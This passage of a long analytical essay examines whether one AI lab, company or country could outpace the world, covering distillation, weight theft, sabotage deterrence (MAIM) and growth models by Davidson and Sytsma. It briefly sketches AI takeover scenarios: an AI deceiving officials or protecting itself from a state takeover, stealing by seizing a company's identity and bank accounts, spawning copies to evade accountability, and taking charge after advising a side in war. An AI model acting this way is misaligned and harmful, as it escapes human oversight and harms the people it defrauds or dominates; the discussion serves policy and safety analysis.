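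All these figures cover models that outsiders can test. Epoch warns that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, and its data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system, AI Co-Mathematician, that has no score. If a company finishes a model four months before releasing it, and rivals match it four months after its release, the real lag may be eight months. But rivals may also have unreleased models, so secrecy distorts the comparison only to the extent that one company holds its models back longer than the others do.

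### How know-how reaches rivals

Ideas spread fastest when they are published, as the Transformer was. Rivals still had to learn how to train large Transformers, and companies can keep that kind of practical knowledge secret.

Researchers take some of the leader's knowledge with them when they change jobs. A researcher who joins a competitor can't legally take the code, but will remember which approaches worked and which failed. California, where several leading American developers have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Less knowledge may spread this way as AI does more of the research, because fewer people will need to understand the whole method.

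A rival can also learn from the leader's product through *distillation*, which means sending a large number of questions to the leader's model and training its own model on the answers. It needs neither the leader's weights nor its training method. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on open-weight models, says that the White House stepped up accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies in late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. Developers who object to distillation usually complain that it breaks their terms of service, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights.

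The accusations do not establish how much of Chinese developers' progress came from distillation. If much of it did, the short lags of 2026 overstate how well these developers could keep up on their own. Distillation mainly helps a follower get closer to the leader, and it requires access to the leader's model, so a leader that stopped selling access would cut off this help.

A rival that stole the leader's weights would get the whole model at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for national AI policy, says that a spy could get into most AI companies with one undisclosed flaw in the messaging app Slack or in an iPhone. The thief would still need hardware to run the model. Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that the set-up Mozilla describes for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips.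 Theft would therefore help another large company or a government much more than a small group. The thief would also get only the current model, while the leader kept its staff and computers and went on developing the next one.

### Models that companies keep back

Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt Hanson's premise that innovators usually sell access to their improvements. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme had already been using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release. Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* calls the American government's approach to granting access to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol unpredictable.

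Some developers that used to publish their weights have become more restrictive too. @IT reports that Meta moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and that Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2. Developers also wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than to check its safety.

These restrictions affect different kinds of access. A customer who pays to use a closed model can get its help with research but can't inspect or change it. Someone who downloads a model's weights can also inspect and change it, but doesn't necessarily learn how the developer trained it. Hanson's premise still fits paid use fairly well, because companies sell the use of most of their models. It fits their newest models less well, and it was never very accurate for their training methods.

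A company can benefit from delaying the release of its newest model. At the rate Epoch measures, the best models improve by about 4.7 points in four months. The figure for Anthropic, which is probably exaggerated, is that each point adds 9% to research effort. If that were right, a company that had its newest model to itself for four months would get about 50% more research from the same people and computers.

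A company can also avoid much of the lost revenue that Hanson expected from secrecy by selling an older model while its own researchers use the new one. It loses little revenue this way while its older models are still the best on sale, but much more once rivals sell something better. Mint reports that uncertainty about access to American models is encouraging customers to use Chinese ones. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, use of the leading American companies' systems rose by two-thirds between May and June 2026, while use of the leading Chinese companies' systems tripled.

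### Can spies keep up with a very fast leader?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden breakthrough. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many competitors, but would be 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. At 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months would equal a thirty-year lead.

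He did not expect leaks and espionage to speed up as much. A human spy has to get a job, earn trust and reach a position with access to the secrets. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans.

One reply is that rivals would have AI too. They could use it to search a competitor's software for flaws, explain stolen code and rerun the experiments behind a method that the leader had kept secret. Kokotajlo accepted that AI might make spying either easier or harder. Project Glasswing illustrates both possibilities. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos's release. An attacker could have used such flaws to steal secrets, but they are useless to a spy once an organisation has repaired them.

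Besides spying, rivals can rediscover the leader's secrets through their own research. If AI makes research ten times faster throughout the field, they can do this about ten times faster too. Kokotajlo later concluded that he had mistakenly treated a lead as a number of secret ideas in one part of his argument and as a length of time in another. Ideas that once took rivals a year to find might take them only five weeks at the faster pace, so the leader would need ten times as many secrets to stay a year ahead.

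He explained this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car always passes each point three seconds after the first. This is what happens if both projects keep all their discoveries to themselves. Published research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, so that most of their speed comes from the wind and the gap in seconds shrinks.

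Whether the lead shrinks in step with the doubling time thus depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its private work. If almost all of it comes from shared research, faster progress gives the leader little extra advantage. If the leader's own AI makes most of the discoveries and nobody else can use them, a four-month lead stays close to four months and becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough, though he did not derive this figure from data.

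Critics also argued that if AI makes the whole economy grow very quickly, investors who can afford to fund a secret project this year may be relatively poor in three years, unless the project has been selling something. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a problem for a company, but noted that a government could tax the growing economy and spend the revenue on its own secret project.

The followers could also pool their research. To gain on the leader, they would have to share discoveries with one another while keeping them secret from the leader, and the more companies joined, the more employees could leak them. A small coalition could keep secrets more easily, but it would have fewer discoveries to share. If it succeeded, it might become the single dominant project its members had feared.

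### State takeover

Rivals that can't match a leader may still be able to stop it. A government doesn't need better AI to stop a company on its territory, because it can seize the company's buildings, cut off their electricity or arrest the managers. It could also take over the project and run it. Christiano expected an economically dominant firm to face this kind of confiscation.

A government takeover of the project would have to come in time. If officials spent three months noticing a breakthrough and arguing about how to respond, an AI whose capability doubled every year would have improved by less than a fifth. An AI whose capability doubled every week would have become about 8,000 times as capable and might be able to deceive the officials or protect itself. Governments are therefore a much better safeguard against a moderate takeoff than against a fast one.

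A government takeover would also leave the lead intact, and other countries might find a state in charge of it more frightening than the company had been. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They imagine a compound in the American desert, full of AI chips and top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. The compound would be easy to spot by satellite, and China would have strong reasons to stop the project before it succeeded.

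### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that the threat of sabotage can prevent any state from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

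On this reasoning, a state that builds a superintelligence will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control and be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Either result threatens a rival's survival, so the rival has good reason to disable the project first. A state that expects this response gains little by racing for a monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues set out an escalating series of actions:

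1. Espionage against a project's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the victim may not notice.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unconnected with AI.

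They think defence would be much harder than attack. Building a huge data centre deep underground might take three to five times as long as an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage it, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each kind of attack would mean, to build data centres away from cities and to let rivals inspect them. An AI inspector could examine a facility's code and report only whether it was developing a dangerous new model, without revealing any secrets. They expect a standoff that delays superintelligence until states can agree on a safer way to build it.

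The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts the paper's claim that such deterrence is already the default. Deterrence works only if every major power believes that superintelligence is possible, that a rival would attack to prevent it, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war. Leaders may not believe any of this until it is too late. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a nuclear bomb is much easier to recognise than the last stage before superintelligence.

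thezvi also doubts that limited sabotage would achieve very much. Companies keep backups, and AI systems that check one another's work may become harder for a human saboteur to fool. Even successful sabotage might cost a project only a few months, while a missile strike on data centres could start a nuclear war.

If rivals are only four months behind, sabotage that delays the leader by four months would let them catch up, as long as nobody sabotaged them in return. But they would have to act before the leader's progress became very fast, and they might have to do it repeatedly. Sabotage is therefore more likely to preserve a balance between powers that are already close than to help one that is far behind catch up.

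If deterrence did work, there could be several powers even if Hanson was wrong about innovation, because a state can disable a project without being able to copy it. But deterrence would do little for companies or countries with no means of sabotage, and it works only if spies can find the target. Today's leading projects need enormous data centres, but if Yudkowsky was right that a far more efficient design could run on ordinary computers, a rival might never find out where the project was.

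## Whether one project or country could outgrow the rest of the world

A leader that nobody copies or stops would still have to become very large to outgrow the world. In a guest contribution to the discussion that Grace led in 2014, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

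Christiano reasoned from what usually happens to new technology. A small group with a technical advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the advantage is big enough to make up for the group's small size. The group usually sells or leases the technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. A country at war may refuse to sell to its enemies, but it has reason to share with allies, so Christiano expected sharing to continue until at most a handful of factions were left. Anyone who expects AI to be different therefore has to explain why. Christiano took Bostrom's main answer to be the possibility of a sudden jump in productivity.

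Even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team the output of only a $10 trillion economy, when the world produced about $80 trillion a year. Christiano acknowledged this in the comments and added that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces.

### Stealing instead of producing

He was replying to the participant who thought that a project might need to overpower only a small part of the world, such as its armies. The same participant also suggested that a project could eventually own most of what other people had made if it stole wealth faster than the world economy grew. In a $100 trillion economy growing 3% a year, this would mean taking more than $3 trillion in the first year.

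Christiano answered that the project would have to be better at theft than the rest of the world. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which needs a lot of people and equipment. Partly for this reason, he thought a rich firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's. He conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict in 2014, because the world was completely unprepared, but he said he would be surprised if it were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

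The participant then described how an AI might steal without open conflict. It could in effect become a company by taking over its name, signature, bank account and online presence. It could also create altered copies of itself that counted as separate entities, so nobody could hold the original responsible for what they did. Like the Italian mafia, it might combine theft with legitimate business while disrupting cooperation among the people trying to stop it.

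These methods might get a project its first few billion dollars. They seem less likely to work for stealing trillions, because banks can freeze accounts and a thief can't easily move a factory or a power station.

Joshua Fox cited the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century, in which Cortés and Pizarro each led a few hundred Spaniards and defeated an empire of millions. Other participants objected that the Spaniards had carried diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and that large numbers of rebels had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo later replied that an AI could find allies too. It might advise one side in a world war and end up in charge after it. If he is right, a project could gain control long before it had half of the world's output, but it would do so by conquest rather than by outgrowing everyone.

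Christiano thought the most realistic way for this to happen was a sudden change in the relative value of resources. If AI research went from being a small part of the economy to being most of its value, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. This would work only if the change were fast and unexpected, since investors who saw it coming would buy the same resources. Such a surprise is harder to imagine in 2026, when large companies already compete for AI chips, data centres and researchers.

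### Counting the doublings

A budget of a billion dollars is about 1/100,000 of today's world output. To match the rest of the world's output, a project of that size would have to double about 17 more times than the world economy does. If the world economy didn't grow, this would take less than a year and a half at one doubling a month, or 17 years at one a year. If the world economy doubled twice in the meantime, the project would have to double 19 times. Grace noted that the extra growth could come from one big jump or from a period of consistently faster growth, which would give rivals more time to respond.

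Leading AI companies are now much larger than Christiano's example. Suppose one of them has revenue of $70 billion a year. World output is a little over $100 trillion, about 1,500 times as much, so the company's revenue would have to double about ten and a half times to match it. The table shows how long each project would take to equal the rest of the world if the world economy grew 3% a year.

| Project's yearly growth | Years from one part in 100,000 | Years from one part in 1,500 |
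|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 31 | 19 |
| Twofold | 17 | 11 |
| Threefold | 11 | 7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 3 |

At threefold annual growth, the larger company's revenue would match world output in seven years. But revenue overstates a company's share of world output, which measures *value added*, or what firms earn from sales minus what they pay other firms for the goods and services they use up. If the company spent $50 billion of its $70 billion in revenue on renting computers, it would add only $20 billion. These costs are hypothetical, but even a correction that large would delay parity with world output by only 14 months at the same growth rate.

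A slowdown would matter far more. Four years of tripling would give the company about $5.7 trillion a year, roughly the output of Germany. Customers would need that much money to spend, and other firms would have to build the chip factories and power stations. If revenue instead tripled in the first year and each later year's growth factor were the square root of the one before (1.73 in the second year, 1.32 in the third), revenue would never exceed nine times its starting level. That is $630 billion, less than 1% of world output. Fast growth from a small base is therefore poor evidence that a company could outgrow the world, which would require something that made growth easier as the company got bigger.

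### An economy whose growth accelerates

Tom Davidson described such a mechanism in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He applied it mainly to countries, and asked whether the country leading in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He called his conclusions speculative and left aside possible military responses.

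If two economies both grow 3% a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson expects this to change after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by which he means AI that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them, so its growth rate would rise. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

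He illustrates the idea with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y(0) / (1 − k × Y(0) × t)

Here *Y* is yearly output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Suppose one economy starts at $30 trillion and another at $20 trillion, and *k* is set so that they initially grow at 3% and 2% a year.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
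| 0 | $30 trillion | $20 trillion | 1.5 |
| 20 | $75 trillion | $33 trillion | 2.25 |
| 30 | $300 trillion | $50 trillion | 6 |
| 33 | $3,000 trillion | $59 trillion | 51 |

The smaller economy is always about 17 years behind on the same curve, but the gap in output that this lag produces keeps growing. A few months after the last row, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, which physical limits would prevent. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything. He finds it plausible that, with the best possible technology, the number of workers and machines could double in weeks.

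### Davidson's four objections

Two countries that trade extensively behave more like one large economy, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries producing the rest traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. With that share, it could refuse to trade and still pull ahead, which would also help it get good terms when it did trade.

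Davidson thinks the United States might outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, a period that includes the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain relative to other countries would take the United States to about 70%. But because the British figures span four centuries, they are little evidence of how quickly this could happen. He adds that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

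A bloc with a bare majority of output would have a much smaller advantage than one with 70%, though. In his equation, a bloc that started with 51% would have to become about 220 times as large before it was ten times the size of the rest of the world, compared with about seven times as large for a bloc that started with 70%. The others would therefore have far longer to copy the bloc with the narrow majority, regroup or persuade a few of its members to change sides.

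Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that make advanced chips. In Davidson's example, a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third, but the United States keeps more than half of what remains and can still outgrow the others. It might use this prospect to negotiate a better deal, or it might reduce its trade gradually so that its output never fell. If economies were doubling every year, they would recover from the sudden break in about 19 months. Davidson therefore doesn't find the objection convincing.

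His example depends on everyone losing the same proportion of output. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and relies heavily on foreign machines. If the break cuts its output by 80% and everyone else's by 50%, its share drops to 37.5%, and it no longer has the majority his argument requires.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that the leader's technology would spread to its rivals. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century because they could adopt existing technology. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign engineers can also buy a chip or a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

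To stop this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies were eager to make. The sales would make the country richer but reduce its share of future world output. Davidson thinks many Americans would also dislike impoverishing other democracies, and themselves, to dominate. He can imagine a government making the effort if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run it. More probably, the United States and its allies might extend their existing controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China might do the same.

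Even a large American lead in AI might spread production around the world, because most factories, manual workers and raw materials are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might tell German workers how to use German machines to build better robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell this advice, the German firms might keep most of the gains. A single American company could charge much more. It could also buy foreign factories over time, or instruct its AI systems not to help foreigners copy its technology. Robots in one country may therefore be owned or controlled by people in another.

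**Precedent.** If people with 51% of world output could leave the other 49% behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members might refuse to join the first group because they feared the second, much like the conspirators in Bostrom's example. Davidson gives four reasons why they might go ahead anyway:

- People stage coups even though this makes later coups more likely.
- A shared ideology, such as democracy, might hold the bloc together.
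- AI might help members make binding promises never to split.
- A single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

He finds the reasons about ideology and government strongest. The last one doesn't help a bloc that has no common government.

He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

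Davidson also suggests that claiming resources in space might make such a lead permanent. Other countries could catch up once technology stopped improving, but a country with 90% of world output might by then have claimed most of the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If countries claimed resources in space in proportion to their output, the leader's share would stay the same. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, a country with 60% of world output might end up with more than 90%.

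### One company against the world's factories

Davidson thinks it much less likely that one company could outgrow the world, but more plausible than he would have expected. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. The monopoly would give it nearly all of the world's thinking capacity, adjusted for quality.

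The company would still need machines, buildings and vehicles to turn its AI's thinking into goods. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. Even if the company spent $1 trillion a year, it could not buy more than half of this, so its factories would have to build more factories before a rival developed equally good AI. Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up.

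| Time for the company's capital to double | What $1 trillion becomes in nine months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion |
| 2 months | $23 trillion |
| 3 months | $8 trillion |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion |

A company could outgrow the rest of the world only if its physical capital doubled every month. Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after the arrival of AGI, so he thought the company probably wouldn't succeed. At that rate, the company would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything.

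He later revised this part of his argument, moving the relevant moment from the arrival of AGI to the end of a software intelligence explosion, when AI would be far more capable. Such an AI might design factories that copy themselves much faster, so he now finds the company's success more plausible, though he still calls it unlikely.

Monthly doubling falls within Hanson's own estimate for machine shops and factories, but the $400 trillion also includes things that take much longer to build, such as power stations. The nine-month lead is also generous, since outside tests in 2026 put several companies within about four months of the leader. With a four-month lead, the company's capital would have to double about every two weeks. The company would also have to persuade its own government not to intervene while it gained more industrial power than most countries have.

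### When an economic lead widens by itself

Sytsma (2026), an economist at the American research organisation RAND, has since built a mathematical model of when leads grow and when they fade. The paper's title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, refers to a situation in which feedback keeps widening a leader's advantage until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter.

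The model has a leader and a follower, which may be countries or blocs. It tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its AI, how widely its economy uses AI, the hardware available to run it, and other capital. It measures these gaps in logarithms. In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Let *x* be the technology gap and *z* the gap in use. Once any temporary head start has ended:

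dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ describe what each gap would do by itself. A negative number means that it shrinks, for example because know-how spreads. *β* measures how much the leader's technology improves because more people use it, and *ρ* measures how much better technology increases use. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, the leader pulls away when

β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

Sytsma gives an example on each side of this threshold. In the "development flywheel", *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, while λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2. The gaps widen because the product of *β* and *ρ*, 0.81, is greater than the product of λ₁ and λ₂, 0.04. In the "scaling wall", *β* is 0.05, *ρ* is 0.1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.25. The first product is then 0.005, which is less than the second, 0.0625, so the gaps close.

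While hardware remains plentiful, the flywheel widens a lead quickly. If the leader starts equally far ahead in technology and use, its lead in income, measured in logarithms, doubles about once a year. A twofold lead becomes fourfold after one year, 16-fold after two and about 250-fold after three. The lead grows even though each gap would shrink by itself, so this result doesn't require AI to improve itself. If better AI helps its owner improve AI faster than the knowledge spreads, λ₁ is positive, and the leader pulls away however weak the other feedback is.

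Hardware can slow or stop this. When chips, data centres or energy run short, the leader can't use more AI until it builds more hardware. Let *μ* be how strongly a lead in income speeds up hardware investment, and λ₃ what the hardware gap would do by itself. The main condition for divergence then becomes

β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ)

In the flywheel example, 0.09 is still greater than 0.02, but the logarithmic gap takes about four and a half years to double instead of one year. In another of Sytsma's examples, the "stable gap", the leader would pull away if hardware were plentiful, because 0.08 is greater than 0.0225. With scarce hardware, the gap eventually closes, because 0.01 is less than 0.015. A hardware shortage therefore protects the follower only if the leader can't use its extra income to end the shortage fast enough.

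### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with randomly chosen values for most of these numbers. The leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead, and this head start then faded. Investment responded quickly in half of the runs and slowly in the other half. The table shows the results with quick investment.

| Head start | Lead fades | Lead widens, but to less than 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
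|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often leads faded. When investment was slow, the share of extreme gaps rose from 38.8% with a three-month head start to 58.4% with a 24-month one. A 100-fold gap requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. Among the other widening leads, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years.

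Of the 2,024 simulations with a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λ₁. Another 80 depended on turning income into hardware, and only two depended on the flywheel alone. Feedback from use to technology could therefore produce extreme dominance without self-improving AI, but it rarely did so before hardware ran short.

These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the parameters, so they are not probabilities that one economy will dominate. The lead widened in 79% of simulations mostly because those ranges make divergence common. λ₁ could be anything from −0.3 to 0.5, so 62.5% of draws gave the leader a self-reinforcing technology gap from the start. *β* and *ρ* could each be anything from 0 to 1. Even if λ₁ and λ₂ take their most negative values, −0.3 and −0.36, about 65% of random pairs of *β* and *ρ* have a product above the threshold of 0.108. Over the full ranges, about 95%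 of draws lead to divergence when hardware is plentiful.

The upper limit for λ₁ is especially important because it depends on how much of its progress a leading project keeps to itself, the question that divides Hanson from Yudkowsky. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress, then assumes that half of this progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader despite imitation. This gives about 0.5. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the result would be about 0.1. Hanson would presumably choose a low figure, while Yudkowsky expects a project's own AI to keep most of its discoveries inside the project. The calculation also describes a gap that widens at a steady pace, but the model applies the result to a gap that widens faster as it grows.

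The model leaves out trade in goods and services, which is the first problem Davidson raises. It also assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers and that its owners can control it. In the model, catching up doesn't get easier as the follower falls further behind. Sytsma accepts that it might, in which case the lead would stop growing at some very large but finite size.

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could recover by acting after the leader's income had reached five times its own. One policy restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and made its hardware harder to expand. At medium strength, this prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6.2% of those with it. Discouraging other countries from using the leader's AI prevented the gap in only 14.5% of cases without self-improving AI and 0.6% of those with it. Acting earlier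 generally worked better. The simulations assume that the follower can impose such restrictions, but a follower with a fifth of the leader's income might struggle to do so.

### From a project to a country or bloc

Hanson denied that a small project could overtake everyone else. Davidson and Sytsma later considered larger competitors. Davidson's main argument requires a country or bloc with more than half of world output, and Sytsma compares two whole economies. Neither gives much reason to think that a small project could overtake everyone else. The closest case is the company in Davidson's scenario, which starts with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of capital.

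Hanson's argument is weaker when applied to a large bloc, because a bloc with most of the world's researchers and factories might make most of the improvements. Hanson would then have to rely much more on diffusion and on companies choosing to sell to everyone, both of which a government could restrict. His broader prediction of a future with many powers could therefore be wrong even if he is right about small projects.

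The change fits Bostrom's argument better than Yudkowsky's. Bostrom thought a government might take over the leading project, and a state could form a singleton. Yudkowsky's small-team scenario would depend on his much stronger claim that an AI could quickly design molecular factories, which might allow the monthly doubling that the company in Davidson's scenario requires. A bloc that left everyone else far behind might also still contain many powers. The allies Davidson counts include the United States, the 27 members of the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, which together have 32 governments.

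A country that outgrew the others would not necessarily be able to rule them. The United States produces more than ten times as much as Russia but can't dictate to it, largely because Russia has nuclear weapons. Sytsma distinguishes economic dominance from the power to coerce. A country with 99% of world output might eventually find a way to disarm its rivals, but until it did, even a very poor state could inflict enough damage to deter conquest.
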